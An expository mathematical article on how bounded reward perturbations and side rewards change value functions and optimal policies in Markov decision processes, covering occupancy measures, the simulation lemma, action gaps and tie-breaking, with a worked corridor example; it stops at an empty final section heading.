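# How bounded reward changes affect optimal policies in Markov decision processes

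## Markov decision processes, task rewards and side rewards

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent making choices over time. Each action earns the agent a numerical reward and may change its situation. The model comes from optimal control and underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from the rewards it receives. A designer writes a reward function for a job, hoping that the behaviour that collects the most reward in the long run will also do the job. Often the agent receives a small extra reward on top of the designer's. The question is how large this extra reward can be before the behaviour that collects the most reward is no longer the best way to do the job.

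Designers add some side rewards deliberately. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the exploration bonus, which the designer adds to the regular reward to encourage the agent to find out what unfamiliar actions do. The bonus is large for actions the agent has seldom tried in a given state. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, subtract a penalty that grows as an action's outcomes stray from a preferred pattern. Other side rewards are meant to help but end up causing problems. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture them even if that means losing the game. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" of reward shaping (the practice of adding rewards to guide learning)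 to extra rewards that lack a particular mathematical form.

### States, actions and values

At each step t, the agent is in a state sₜ from a finite set S and picks an action aₜ from a finite set A. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which, by the Markov property, depends only on the current state s and action a. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, since the modeller can include in the state whatever parts of the past still matter. The task reward R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s when the reward function expresses only the intended task.

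Later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and a reward t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward; with γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still keeps 37% of its weight. The weights of all steps together come to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ),

which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Murphy offers another way to read the same number: discounting by γ amounts to assuming a probability of 1−γ that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 expects to live for something like a hundred steps.

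A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its value from a state s is the discounted reward the agent can expect when it starts there and follows the rule:

V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ].

The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation, except that the agent takes action a now, regardless of π, and follows π afterwards.

An optimal policy π* has the highest value from every state. It is not obvious that such a thing exists, since the best plan from one starting point might conflict with the best plan from another. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove that there is no conflict. Some single deterministic policy, which looks only at the current state, does best from every state at once, even against policies that randomise or remember the whole past. Write V* and Q* for its value and action value. Then

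Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′),

with the sum running over next states s′, and π* picks in each state an action with the highest Q*. One can therefore check whether a policy is optimal one state at a time.

### Value as occupancy times reward

The formula for V^π adds up reward step by step. For questions about changing the reward it helps to group the same sum differently, by what the agent does instead of when it does it. Fix a starting state. The discounted occupancy of a state-action pair under π is

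d^π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

or, in the words of *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020), the "(discounted) expected number of visits" to the pair. A visit now counts as 1, a visit at the next step as γ, and so on. Since the reward for a pair is the same on every visit, swapping the order of summation gives

V^π(s₀) = Σ d^π(s, a) R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs. An action value has the same form; one only has to compute the occupancy with the first action fixed.

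The agent is at exactly one state-action pair at each step, so the occupancies of any policy sum to 1/(1−γ), and policies differ only in how they distribute this total. (Agarwal and colleagues multiply the occupancies by 1−γ so that they sum to 1 and form a probability distribution.) The occupancies depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so adding δ(s, a) to the reward changes the value of a fixed policy by exactly Σ d^π(s, a) δ(s, a).

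The agent has to reach a state before it can act there, which limits how the total can be spread. The occupancy of a state, summed over its actions, must equal its starting weight (1 for the starting state, 0 for the others) plus γ times the occupancy that flows in from the pairs that lead to it. Agarwal and colleagues show that this is the only constraint besides non-negativity, so any set of numbers that satisfies both is the occupancy of some policy. Dividing the occupancy of each pair by the occupancy of its state gives the policy. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore treats the occupancy, rather than the policy, as the primary solution.

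Under Sutton and Barto's convention, every policy has the same total weight even in tasks that end. When a task ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. The steps after the end still count toward the total weight but add no reward.

### A corridor

In this example, an agent starts ten moves from the goal in a corridor, and the discount factor is γ = 0.99. The move that reaches the goal gives a task reward of 1 and ends the task. No other step gives any task reward. The agent can move on from any cell before the goal, but it can wait in place only in the start cell.

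The first reward in the sum has weight 1, so a reward on the tenth move has weight 0.99⁹. Going at once is therefore worth 0.99⁹ = 0.9135. Waiting once and then going pushes the goal back by one step and is worth 0.99¹⁰ = 0.9044. These two numbers are the action values Q* of moving and of waiting in the start cell, and the optimal policy is to go. The occupancies look like this:

| Plan from the start cell | Waiting | All ten moves | The last move alone | After the end | Task value |
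|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 0 | 9.562 | 0.9135 | 90.438 | 0.9135 |
| Wait once, then go | 1 | 9.466 | 0.9044 | 89.534 | 0.9044 |
| Wait for ever | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each row, the occupancies of the waiting, the ten moves and the time after the end add up to 100. Only the last move earns task reward, and that reward is 1, so the move's occupancy equals the task value. An agent that leaves at once has about 90% of its total occupancy left when the task ends. If it waited at the start cell instead, it could use much of that occupancy to collect a small reward there.

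If waiting gives a small reward b each time, an agent that waits forever gets a return of 100b. Reaching the goal still gives a reward of 1, and the designer still wants the agent to reach it.

### Two ways to bound an extra reward

A reward perturbation δ is any function added to the task reward R, so that the agent maximises R + δ. It is bounded by ε if |δ(s, a)| ≤ ε for every state s and action a. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) also measures a reward change by its largest size at any state and action. The size of δ matters only relative to the task reward, because multiplying both R and δ by the same positive constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

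The definition also assumes that δ is a fixed function of state and action. An exploration bonus that shrinks as the agent tries things fits only if the state includes a record of what the agent has tried. Wu and colleagues similarly limit their theorems to penalties that do not change as the agent learns.

Many extras have a known sign. A side reward only adds: 0 ≤ δ(s, a) ≤ b at every step, as with the payment for waiting. The penalty of Wu and colleagues only subtracts, and the same reasoning covers it with the signs reversed. One could call a side reward a perturbation bounded by b. That is true but wasteful, because

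δ(s, a) = b/2 + δ′(s, a), with |δ′(s, a)| ≤ b/2.

The constant b/2 adds b/2 times the total occupancy to each policy's value. The total occupancy is 1/(1−γ) for every policy, so the constant raises all values by b/(2(1−γ)) and does not change the policies' ranking. For choosing a policy, a side reward between 0 and b is therefore equivalent to a perturbation bounded by ε = b/2. In the corridor, this perturbation δ′ is b/2 for waiting and −b/2 for everything else.

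"Everything else" has to include the steps after the task has ended. In a pair of exercises, Sutton and Barto ask what adding a constant to all rewards does in a task that continues for ever and in one that ends, and the answers differ. If the agent in the corridor receives an extra 0.03 at every step, with no other reward for waiting, the effect depends on whether the extra reward continues after the goal. If it continues, it adds 3 to the value of every plan, and going at once is still better than waiting for ever, by 3.9135 to 3. If it stops at the goal, it acts as a side reward for not finishing. Going at once is then worth about 1.20 and waiting for ever is still worth 3, so the agent does better never to finish.

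*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the same problem for reward functions learned from preferences, where the data can leave a constant undetermined and that constant then determines whether ending the task is desirable. Wu and colleagues note the opposite case, in which a constant penalty that runs until the end favours ending early. The way a task is written down can also hide the problem. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) drops the absorbing state and instead sets the discount to zero on the final transition. This describes the same task, but the occupancies of different policies no longer have the same total, so the b/2 argument fails unless one restores the missing weight.

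### Value, choice and loss

Three questions about a perturbation δ are easy to confuse: how much it changes the value of a fixed policy, whether π* stays optimal, and how much task value the agent loses if it switches to a policy π′ that is optimal for R + δ. Task value is computed with R alone, so the loss is V^π*(s) − V^π′(s).

A reward change can affect the optimal values, the optimal policy and the agent's task value in almost any combination. Adding the same constant to every reward in a process that never ends can change every value by a large amount without changing which actions are optimal. When actions tie, even a small change can alter which ones are optimal. Wu and colleagues give a one-step example in which two actions both earn a task reward of 1 but incur different penalties. Any positive weight on the penalty makes one of the actions suboptimal, but the agent loses no task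 value by dropping it. Ties are also central to Xu's account of unstable behaviour in language models, in which the optimal action values change continuously with the reward while the optimal policy can jump.

By standard bounds, a reward perturbation of at most ε changes the value of any policy by at most ε/(1−γ), and an optimal action stays optimal if its lead over the alternatives is large enough. Neither bound by itself gives the loss in task value, as the corridor example shows. With a reward of b = 0.005 for each wait, the value of waiting forever rises from 0 to 0.5, but going at once is still worth 0.9135, so the agent goes and loses no task value. With b = 0.02, waiting forever is worth 2, so the agent waits. It never reaches the goal and loses the whole 0.9135, even though a single wait reduces task value by only 0.9135 − 0.9044, or about 0.009. The loss is total because waiting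 returns the agent to the same state, where a deterministic policy that waits once waits every time.

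## How much a bounded reward change can alter value

A short proof shows that a reward perturbation δ of size at most ε can change a policy's value by at most ε/(1−γ), and the same bound holds for the optimal value. The argument also limits how much task value an agent can lose by optimising R + δ instead of R.

W^π(s) is the value of policy π from state s when the agent collects R + δ, and W*(s) is the highest such value over any policy. V^π and V* still include only task reward.

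### Two proofs

Since δ leaves the occupancies of a fixed policy unchanged, the two values of π differ only by the extra reward the agent picks up on the way:

W^π(s) − V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ δ(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ].

The reward change at step t changes the value by at most γᵗε in either direction, so all steps together change it by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ). For a side reward between 0 and b, the difference in value is between 0 and b/(1−γ).

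Bounding the change in optimal value takes one more step, because the optimal policy may also change. Let π* be optimal for R, with value V*, and π′ be optimal for R + δ, with value W*. If the agent keeps following π* after the change, its value falls by at most ε/(1−γ), so W*(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε/(1−γ). Similarly, the agent could have followed π′ before the change, so V*(s) ≥ W*(s) − ε/(1−γ). The two optimal values are therefore within ε/(1−γ) of each other, even if π* and π′ choose different actions in every state.

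The second proof works with action values and never looks at a whole run. Let Q* be the optimal action values for R and Q′ those for R + δ. Each satisfies the one-step equation for Q* given earlier, called the Bellman equation, with its own reward. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

Q′(s, a) − Q*(s, a) = δ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ max Q′(s′, ·) − max Q*(s′, ·) ].

Let M be the largest absolute difference between Q′ and Q* over all states and actions. If two lists of numbers differ by at most M in each entry, their maxima also differ by at most M. The right-hand side is therefore at most ε + γM in absolute value for every state-action pair, including the pair where the difference is M. So M ≤ ε + γM, which rearranges to M ≤ ε/(1−γ). Xu gives this proof, calls the result standard, and states it for continuous as well as finite sets of states and actions. It is a contraction argument,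 since looking one step ahead shrinks any difference in future values by the factor γ.

The contraction argument also gives a sharper bound. The notes *Model approximation* (2024) replace ε with m, the largest amount by which a one-step update under the new reward changes the old optimal value V* in any state. The optimal value then changes by at most m/(1−γ). In the corridor with b = 0.01, waiting once and then going is worth 0.9044 + 0.01 = 0.9144 under the new reward, while going at once is worth 0.9135. The difference before rounding is 0.000865, and the update changes no other cell, so m = 0.000865. Dividing by 1−γ = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.0865. The agent can now get 1.0 by waiting forever, which is 0.0865 more than before, so the sharper bound is exact here, while the general bound allows a rise of up to 1.0.

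### When the bound is exact

The general bound holds with equality at an absorbing state where the reward changes by ε at every step, because the value of that state changes by exactly ε/(1−γ). So no smaller bound can hold for all Markov decision processes. If the agent needs k steps to reach the absorbing state, and δ is zero on the way, the value of the starting state changes by γᵏε/(1−γ).

Most policies spend only part of their time where the extra reward is. An extra ε on each of the ten moves in the corridor raises the value of going at once by 9.562ε, compared with the bound of 100ε, because those moves have a total occupancy of 9.562. An extra ε for waiting raises the value of waiting forever by the full 100ε. When δ is positive in some places and negative in others, its effects can also partly cancel along a run.

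The constant perturbation δ = ε also attains the bound, and for every policy at once, even though it leaves their ranking unchanged.

### What the agent loses at its task

A designer usually cares less about W* than about V^π′, the task value of the policy that the changed reward selects. Three inequalities connect it to the best task value:

V^π′(s) ≥ W^π′(s) − ε/(1−γ) ≥ W^π*(s) − ε/(1−γ) ≥ V^π*(s) − 2ε/(1−γ).

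The first and last steps apply the value bound to π′ and to π*. The middle step holds because π′ is optimal for R + δ. So the agent loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) of task value. The factor of 2 arises because the perturbation can raise the value of π′ by ε/(1−γ) and lower the value of π* by the same amount. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same argument for an agent that learns its policy in an inaccurate model of the environment, and also get twice the error for a single policy.

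For a side reward between 0 and b the loss is at most b/(1−γ), since such a reward ranks policies exactly as a perturbation of size b/2 does. One can also prove this directly, as Wu and colleagues do for penalties. Write B(π) for the discounted side reward that π collects. Because π′ is optimal for the sum of the two rewards, V^π′ + B(π′) is at least V^π* + B(π*). Rearranging gives

V^π* − V^π′ ≤ B(π′) − B(π*) ≤ b/(1−γ).

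The middle expression is often much smaller than the last one. An agent never gives up more task value than it gains in side reward, so if the intended policy already collects most of the side reward, the agent can lose only a little task value.

In the corridor with b = 0.01, waiting forever collects 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 and going at once is worth 0.9135, so the agent waits. It loses all 0.9135 of its task value, against a bound of 1.0. The gap between the loss and the bound, 0.0865, is also the difference between what the agent collects by waiting and what it would collect by going at once. As b decreases towards the size at which the agent switches, a little over 0.009, this gap approaches zero.

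So the loss bound is not a gross overestimate here, but that doesn't make it useful as a guarantee. No policy in the corridor has negative task value, so an agent at the start can never lose more than 0.9135, whatever the side reward is. A bound of 1.0 therefore rules nothing out. At b = 0.005 the bound is 0.5, which rules out total failure, but the agent goes at once and loses nothing. Showing that the loss is zero requires comparing the actions, which the loss bound does not do.

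This assumes that the agent finds an exact optimum for the changed reward. If its policy falls short of that optimum by up to η, the same inequalities bound the loss by b/(1−γ) + η. Wu and colleagues point out that the theory does not give a value of η for an actual training run.

Some algorithms change the reward on purpose and rely on the loss being small. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) analyses one that estimates the environment from samples, then adds an independent random number between 0 and ξ to the reward of each state-action pair before it plans. With high probability, the random numbers break every tie and leave a single optimal policy, which makes the statistical analysis easier. They are a side reward of size ξ, so with γ = 0.99 and ξ = 0.0001, planning with them loses at most 0.01 of value in the estimated environment.

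### How a second factor of 1/(1−γ) gets in

Deriving the loss bound from a published result about errors in estimated values gives a number that is far too large. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors of this kind could lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. Researchers were then starting to replace exact tables of values with approximations. Singh and Yee tightened an earlier bound of Bertsekas by a factor of γ and extended it to action values.

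Their results concern a greedy policy, which always picks the action that looks best according to the estimates. There are three versions:

- If the estimated state values are within η of V*, and the agent knows the true rewards and transitions when it looks one step ahead, it loses at most 2γη/(1−γ).
- If it also has the rewards wrong by up to α, it loses at most (2γη + 2α)/(1−γ).
- If it uses estimated action values that are within η of Q*, it loses at most 2η/(1−γ).

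The notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* prove the first and third of these again in modern notation.

Now take an agent that is optimal for R + δ. Its action values Q′ are within ε/(1−γ) of Q*, by the contraction argument, and it is greedy with respect to Q′. Putting η = ε/(1−γ) into the version for action values gives

2η/(1−γ) = 2ε/(1−γ)².

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 20, while the direct argument gives 0.2. Both are valid upper bounds, but a designer who saw only the first, which is a hundred times larger, might reject a harmless reward.

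The action-value version applies here because the state-value version assumes that the agent looks one step ahead with the true reward R, while an agent that optimises R + δ looks ahead with R + δ. The state-value version also works if it includes the error in the reward. With η = ε/(1−γ) and α = ε, it gives (2γε/(1−γ) + 2ε)/(1−γ), which again simplifies to 2ε/(1−γ)².

Singh and Yee's bound is tight for arbitrary errors. Suppose a single state has two actions that both lead back to it, and the first pays 0.2 more per step than the second. If the estimate for the first action is 0.1 too low and the estimate for the second is 0.1 too high, the two look equal. An agent that picks the second every time loses 0.2 × 100 = 20, the most the bound allows.

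A reward change of 0.001 cannot produce errors like these. It can move individual action values by as much as 0.1, but in this example both actions lead back to the same state, so they share a future and nearly all of the error. The reward change can move the two values relative to each other by only 0.002. It can therefore close the gap only if the second action is within 0.002 per step of the first, and choosing the second forever then loses at most 0.2 in value. The errors of two actions can differ by much more if the actions lead to separate futures, for instance to two absorbing states, one where δ is always ε and one where it is always −ε. But then the agent makes the bad choice only once. Chaining the two bounds assumes both that the error is as large as possible and that the agent can repeat the bad choice forever.

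The standard way to check an approximate solution is loose in the same way. In practice V* is unknown, so *Upper bounds on policy loss* suggests measuring how much the estimate changes in one round of updating, dividing by 1−γ to bound the error in value, and then applying the bound for greedy policies. The result again has (1−γ)² in the denominator. *Model approximation* finds the direct route tighter by a factor of 1/(1−γ). When only the reward differs, its theorem gives the 2ε/(1−γ) derived above.

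Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss of discounted reward may be a complete failure at the task, and this applies equally to the direct bound. If the corridor agent had γ = 0.5, the goal would be worth only 0.5⁹ = 0.00195 at the start. A side reward of b = 0.001 per step for waiting would be worth 0.002 over an endless wait, so the agent would never leave. The loss bound, b/(1−γ), is also 0.002, which looks negligible next to the reward of 1 for reaching the goal but is more than the whole task is worth from the start cell.

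### Reward errors and transition errors

The value bound is one half of a well-known result called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 for agents that learn a model of their environment while they explore. Such a model has errors in its rewards and also in its transition probabilities. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's rewards are wrong by at most ε_R, and its next-state probabilities are wrong by at most ε_T, summing the absolute errors over next states. In the form Lobel and Parr give, the lemma limits the error in the value of any policy to

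ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T / (2(1−γ)²).

When ε_T = 0, only the first term remains, which is the bound proved above. A side reward is therefore a milder modelling error than one that changes the transitions. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.04 can change a value by 4. For a transition error of 0.04, which means sending 2% of the probability to the wrong states, the formula gives a bound of 198. The actual worst case must be smaller, since no value in this setting exceeds 100.

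Lobel and Parr found where the excess comes from. The usual proof lets the model send another ε_T/2 of the probability to the wrong states at every step, as if none of it had gone wrong before. After enough steps it has misplaced more probability than there is. They track instead how much the true and modelled distributions over states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ remains after t steps. Summing over steps gives a new bound:

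1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1 − γ(1−ε_T/2)).

For the transition error of 0.04, the expression gives about 66 instead of 198. With ε_T = 0 it reduces to ε_R/(1−γ), so the lemma improves only the transition part of the bound, because the reward part was already tight.

To show that their bound is the best possible, Lobel and Parr use two absorbing states, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. In the faulty model, the first state's reward is only 1 − ε_R, and it moves to the second state with probability ε_T/2 at each step. The error in the first state's value then equals the bound. Without the transitions to the second state, this is the earlier absorbing-state example, in which the reward is too low by ε_R at every step.

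*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) still applies the older form of the lemma, to a continuous-control method that adds random noise to the agent's actions when computing their values. The noise has the same effect on values as averaging each reward and each set of transition probabilities over nearby actions. If the reward changes only gradually between nearby actions, the averaged reward stays close to the original, and the lemma limits the resulting error in value.

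### Fixed numbers of steps and long-run averages

Discounting affects the first proof only through the total weight of the steps. This weight is H if the agent acts for exactly H steps and every step counts fully, and 1 if the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run.

| What the agent maximises | Largest change in a policy's value | Largest task loss, perturbation up to ε | Largest task loss, side reward up to b |
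|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | ε/(1−γ) | 2ε/(1−γ) | b/(1−γ) |
| Total reward over H steps | Hε | 2Hε | Hb |
| Average reward per step | ε | 2ε | b |

Lobel and Parr give the older form of the simulation lemma for H steps as Hε_R + H(H−1)ε_T/4. The contribution of the reward error ε_R grows linearly with the number of steps, and that of the transition error ε_T grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

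Two settings with the same loss bound can have very different outcomes. If the corridor agent has 100 steps, no discounting and b = 0.01, the loss bound is Hb = 1.0, the same as for γ = 0.99. But its policy can now depend on how many steps are left. The best plan is to wait 90 times, collecting 0.9, and then make the ten moves, for a total of 1.9 and no loss of task value. Each wait leaves the agent with fewer steps, whereas without a deadline it would face the same choice after every wait.

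*Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Gajane and Auer, 2019) bounds how much the optimal average reward can change when rewards and transitions both change, assuming the agent can get from any state to any other. The optimal average reward changes by at most the largest reward change, plus the largest transition change times a factor that depends on the environment. This factor is no larger than the environment's diameter, which measures how long the agent needs to get from one state to another. If only the rewards change, the optimal average reward changes by at most the largest reward change. Ortner and colleagues use the bound for environments that drift over time, adding up the changes from one step to the next.

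The missing multiplier does not make side rewards less dangerous under this criterion, because the task reward is averaged too. Suppose reaching the goal sends the corridor agent back to the start, where it can earn the reward again. Going at once then earns 1 every ten moves, or 0.1 per step, so a side reward of 0.01 for waiting is too small to change the optimal policy. In the original corridor, the agent reaches the goal only once, and a single reward of 1 averages to zero over an endless run, so any positive b makes waiting the better choice. The agent then never reaches the goal, but the loss in average task reward is also zero.

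## The action gap and when the optimal action is safe

The action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. If the gap is large enough, a small extra reward cannot change which action is best.

For a state s and an action a that π* does not pick there, the gap is

Δ(s, a) = Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a).

Δ on its own denotes the smallest gap over all states and all such actions. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) uses "action gap" for the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. In the corridor, the agent has a choice only in the start cell, so the only gap is 0.99⁹ − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.00914.

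### One deviation or a whole policy

The action gap is the value lost by deviating from π* once at s, but a policy that deviates on every visit to s can lose much more. For this reason, Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, objects to the action gap and instead defines a policy gap, the smallest difference in value at s between a policy and any deterministic policy that acts differently there. In the corridor, the only other deterministic policy waits forever, so the policy gap is 0.9135, a hundred times the action gap.

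The ratio is not always so large. In an example by Bellemare and colleagues, an agent can eat cake for a reward of 1 or abstain for a reward of 0. Each time it eats, it has a 50% chance of entering a bad state that it can never leave. The bad state's value is set so that eating once and then always abstaining is worth −c, while never eating is worth 0, so the action gap is c. A policy of always eating loses c/(1−γ/2), or about 1.98c when γ = 0.99. The loss is this small because the agent soon gets stuck and can't repeat the mistake.

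One formula covers both cases. Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps*, show that in tasks with a fixed number of steps, the return a policy gives up is the expected sum of the action gaps it meets along the way. With discounting, this becomes

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = Σ d^π(s, a) Δ(s, a),

where Δ(s, a) = 0 for the action π* picks. Waiting for ever in the corridor meets a gap of 0.00914 with a total weight of 100, which gives the 0.9135. In the cake example, the expected discounted number of cakes is 1/(1−γ/2).

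The formula also shows how a policy can make a mistake and lose less than the action gap. Dann and colleagues give the example of a driver who has just run a red light at a crowded intersection. Steering can still make the crash slightly less severe, so there is a small action gap. But the best policy never runs the light, so a policy that also stops there loses nothing, even if it would steer badly after running the light.

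### The standard guarantee

Let Q′ be the optimal action values for R + δ. By the value bound, Q′ is within ε/(1−γ) of Q* for every state and action. In the worst case the perturbation lowers the value of the best action by this amount and raises the value of an alternative by the same amount:

Q′(s, π*(s)) − Q′(s, a) ≥ Δ(s, a) − 2ε/(1−γ).

If 2ε/(1−γ) < Δ, the right-hand side is positive for every state and every alternative action. The policy π* then still picks the action with the highest value in every state, so it is the only optimal policy for R + δ.

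The inequality holds separately in each state. In *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, Pokou (2026) proves that if action values change by at most η, the optimal action can change only in states where the gap between the best and second-best actions is at most 2η. A near-tie in one state therefore does not make the optimal action in another state less safe. Pokou studies problems in which the optimal policy divides a continuous state space into regions, with one action per region. If action values vary continuously with the state, the gap is zero on the borders between regions. A small perturbation can move these borders, but it cannot change the optimal action in states where the gap exceeds 2η.

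The proof uses only the distance between Q′ and Q*, so it works for other errors too. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) applies it to learned estimates: an agent that picks the best-looking action follows π* if its estimates are all within Δ/2 of Q*. If the reward has changed and the agent also estimates Q′ with an error of up to η, the two errors add up, and the condition becomes

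η + ε/(1−γ) < Δ/2.

Learning errors alone can exceed Δ/2. Denis ran a learning algorithm with an error tolerance of 0.05 on a task with a small reward nearby and a large one further off. The discount factor was barely high enough to make the large reward the better choice, and the measured policy gap was only about 0.0005. In all five runs the agent took the small reward.

A side reward between 0 and b leaves the optimal action unchanged if b/(1−γ) < Δ. This follows from the equivalence with a perturbation of size b/2, but Wu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for penalties directly, assuming that every state has a unique optimal action. Let C be the largest penalty at any step and β the weight the designer gives to penalties. By the value bound, penalties lower every action value by between 0 and βC/(1−γ). At worst, the best action loses the full amount and the alternative loses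 nothing, so the best action remains optimal if βC/(1−γ) < Δ. With a side reward, the worst case is that the alternative gains b/(1−γ) and the best action gains nothing.

### When the guarantee is exact

Wu and colleagues give a one-step example in which this condition identifies the exact point where the agent switches actions. The first action has a task reward of 1 and a penalty of log 4 (about 1.386), and the second has no reward or penalty. If the penalty has weight β, the first action has value 1 − 1.386β and the second has value 0. The agent therefore switches to the second action when β passes 1/log 4 ≈ 0.721, and its task reward drops from 1 to 0. The guarantee holds for every β below this same threshold, because the gap is 1, the largest penalty is log 4 and γ = 0.

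The guarantee is exact here because the whole penalty falls on the best action and there are no later steps. It can also be exact over long runs. Suppose one action earns 1, another earns 0, and each leads to its own absorbing state with no further task reward. The gap is then 1. Let δ be −ε for the first action and every step after it, and +ε for the second action and every step after it. The first action's lead shrinks by exactly 2ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the second action becomes better once ε exceeds 0.005, which is where the guarantee stops applying.

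So no weaker condition on ε, γ and Δ alone can be valid for every Markov decision process. A weaker condition must also account for where the actions lead. Another example from Wu and colleagues shows that checking the extra reward on the actions themselves is not enough. One action has no penalty but leads to a state with a penalty of 1 at every later step, while the other has a penalty of 1 and leads to a state with none. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 9 for the first action and 1 for the second.

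### The guarantee in the corridor

In the corridor, Δ = 0.00914 and 1−γ = 0.01, so the guarantee covers only side rewards with b < 0.0000914. But the agent doesn't switch until b exceeds about 0.00914, a hundred times this limit.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for π* to be safe, so the optimal action may stay the same even when the condition fails. Suppose the agent gets the side reward for the ten moves instead of for waiting. The condition still fails for any b above 0.0000914, since it depends only on the size of the side reward. But the agent collects the most side reward by going at once, so no value of b will make it wait.

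A larger gap does not by itself make the guarantee less pessimistic. Denis describes a corridor where the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step once it is at the goal. If the goal is ten moves away and γ = 0.99, the gap between going straight there and waiting one step first is 0.904, about a hundred times larger than before. The guarantee covers b up to 0.00904. But waiting forever beats going to the goal only when b exceeds 0.904, so the guarantee is again too pessimistic by a factor of a hundred.

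Comparing whole policies gives a much better answer in the original corridor. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) points out that if an upper bound on the loss is smaller than the difference in return between the best policy and the next best, the loss must be zero. The comparison has to be within a finite set of policies, since randomised policies can come arbitrarily close to the best. The corridor's two deterministic policies differ in return by 0.9135, and the loss bound b/(1−γ) is below that for every b below 0.00914, which is where the agent actually switches.

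Comparing whole policies has drawbacks, though. Twenty states with two actions each allow more than a million deterministic policies but have only twenty action gaps. The difference in return can also be tiny even when one policy makes a serious mistake, if the agent rarely reaches the state where the mistake occurs. And a comparison from one starting state does not show what the agent would do in states it never reaches from there.

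Both tests require knowledge of the task that a designer may not have. Computing the smallest gap exactly requires Q*, and a designer who has Q* has already solved the task. For this reason, Wu and colleagues call their condition "not a practical certificate" unless the gap and the largest penalty are known.

### Ties

When two actions tie for best, the gap between them is zero, and no positive ε satisfies the condition. Suppose the start cell opens onto two corridors, left and right, each leading to the goal in ten moves. Going left and going right are both worth 0.9135, so an optimal agent might always go left. Adding a reward of one millionth for each move in the right corridor makes going right the only optimal choice.

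Xu traces such jumps to the last step, when the agent picks the action with the highest value. A small reward change moves the values only a little, but if two actions start with equal values, it can abruptly change which action has the higher value.

A small enough perturbation of the rewards can remove an action that was tied for best from the set of optimal actions, but it cannot add an action that was strictly worse, because it cannot close the gap between that action's value and the optimal value.

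Xu also proves that an arbitrarily small reward change can always break a tie. Let a₁ and a₂ be tied for best in a state s₀, and suppose the agent picks a₁. The aim is to make a₂ the only optimal action. Changing the reward directly is awkward, because a change at one state also affects the value of every state from which the agent can reach it. So Xu starts from the action values and works back to the reward.

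With finitely many states and actions, the construction is short. Pick a small number x > 0 and let Q_x be the same as Q* except that the value of a₂ in s₀ is higher by x. Then define a new reward function by rearranging the Bellman equation:

R_x(s, a) = Q_x(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q_x(s′, ·).

By design, Q_x satisfies the Bellman equation for R_x. That equation has only one solution, so Q_x gives the optimal action values for R_x. In s₀, the value of a₂ now exceeds that of a₁ by x, and its lead over every action that was already worse has also grown by x, so a₂ is the only optimal action there.

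Replacing Q* with Q_x changes the first term on the right by at most x and the second by at most γx, so R_x differs from R by at most (1+γ)x. The change adds x to the reward for taking a₂ in s₀, and it subtracts γx times the probability of arriving in s₀ from the reward for every action in every state. The subtraction offsets the increase of x in the value of being in s₀, so the only action value that changes is that of a₂ in s₀.

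As x approaches zero, R_x approaches R, but the agent must pick a₂ for every positive x and picks a₁ at x = 0. The policy is therefore discontinuous at R, and it would be even if the agent chose at random between the tied actions under R.

Adding x only to the reward for a₂ in s₀ would also break the tie. This could raise the value of any other action only through a later return to s₀, so the added reward would be discounted. Xu's construction has the advantage of giving the exact new action values.

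Xu shows that the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward when the optimal action is unique in every state, both for R and for all reward functions close to it. If there are finitely many states and actions and R has a unique optimal policy, the smallest gap Δ is positive. By the standard guarantee, the policy then does not change at all for perturbations smaller than Δ(1−γ)/2.

### What a switch between tied actions costs

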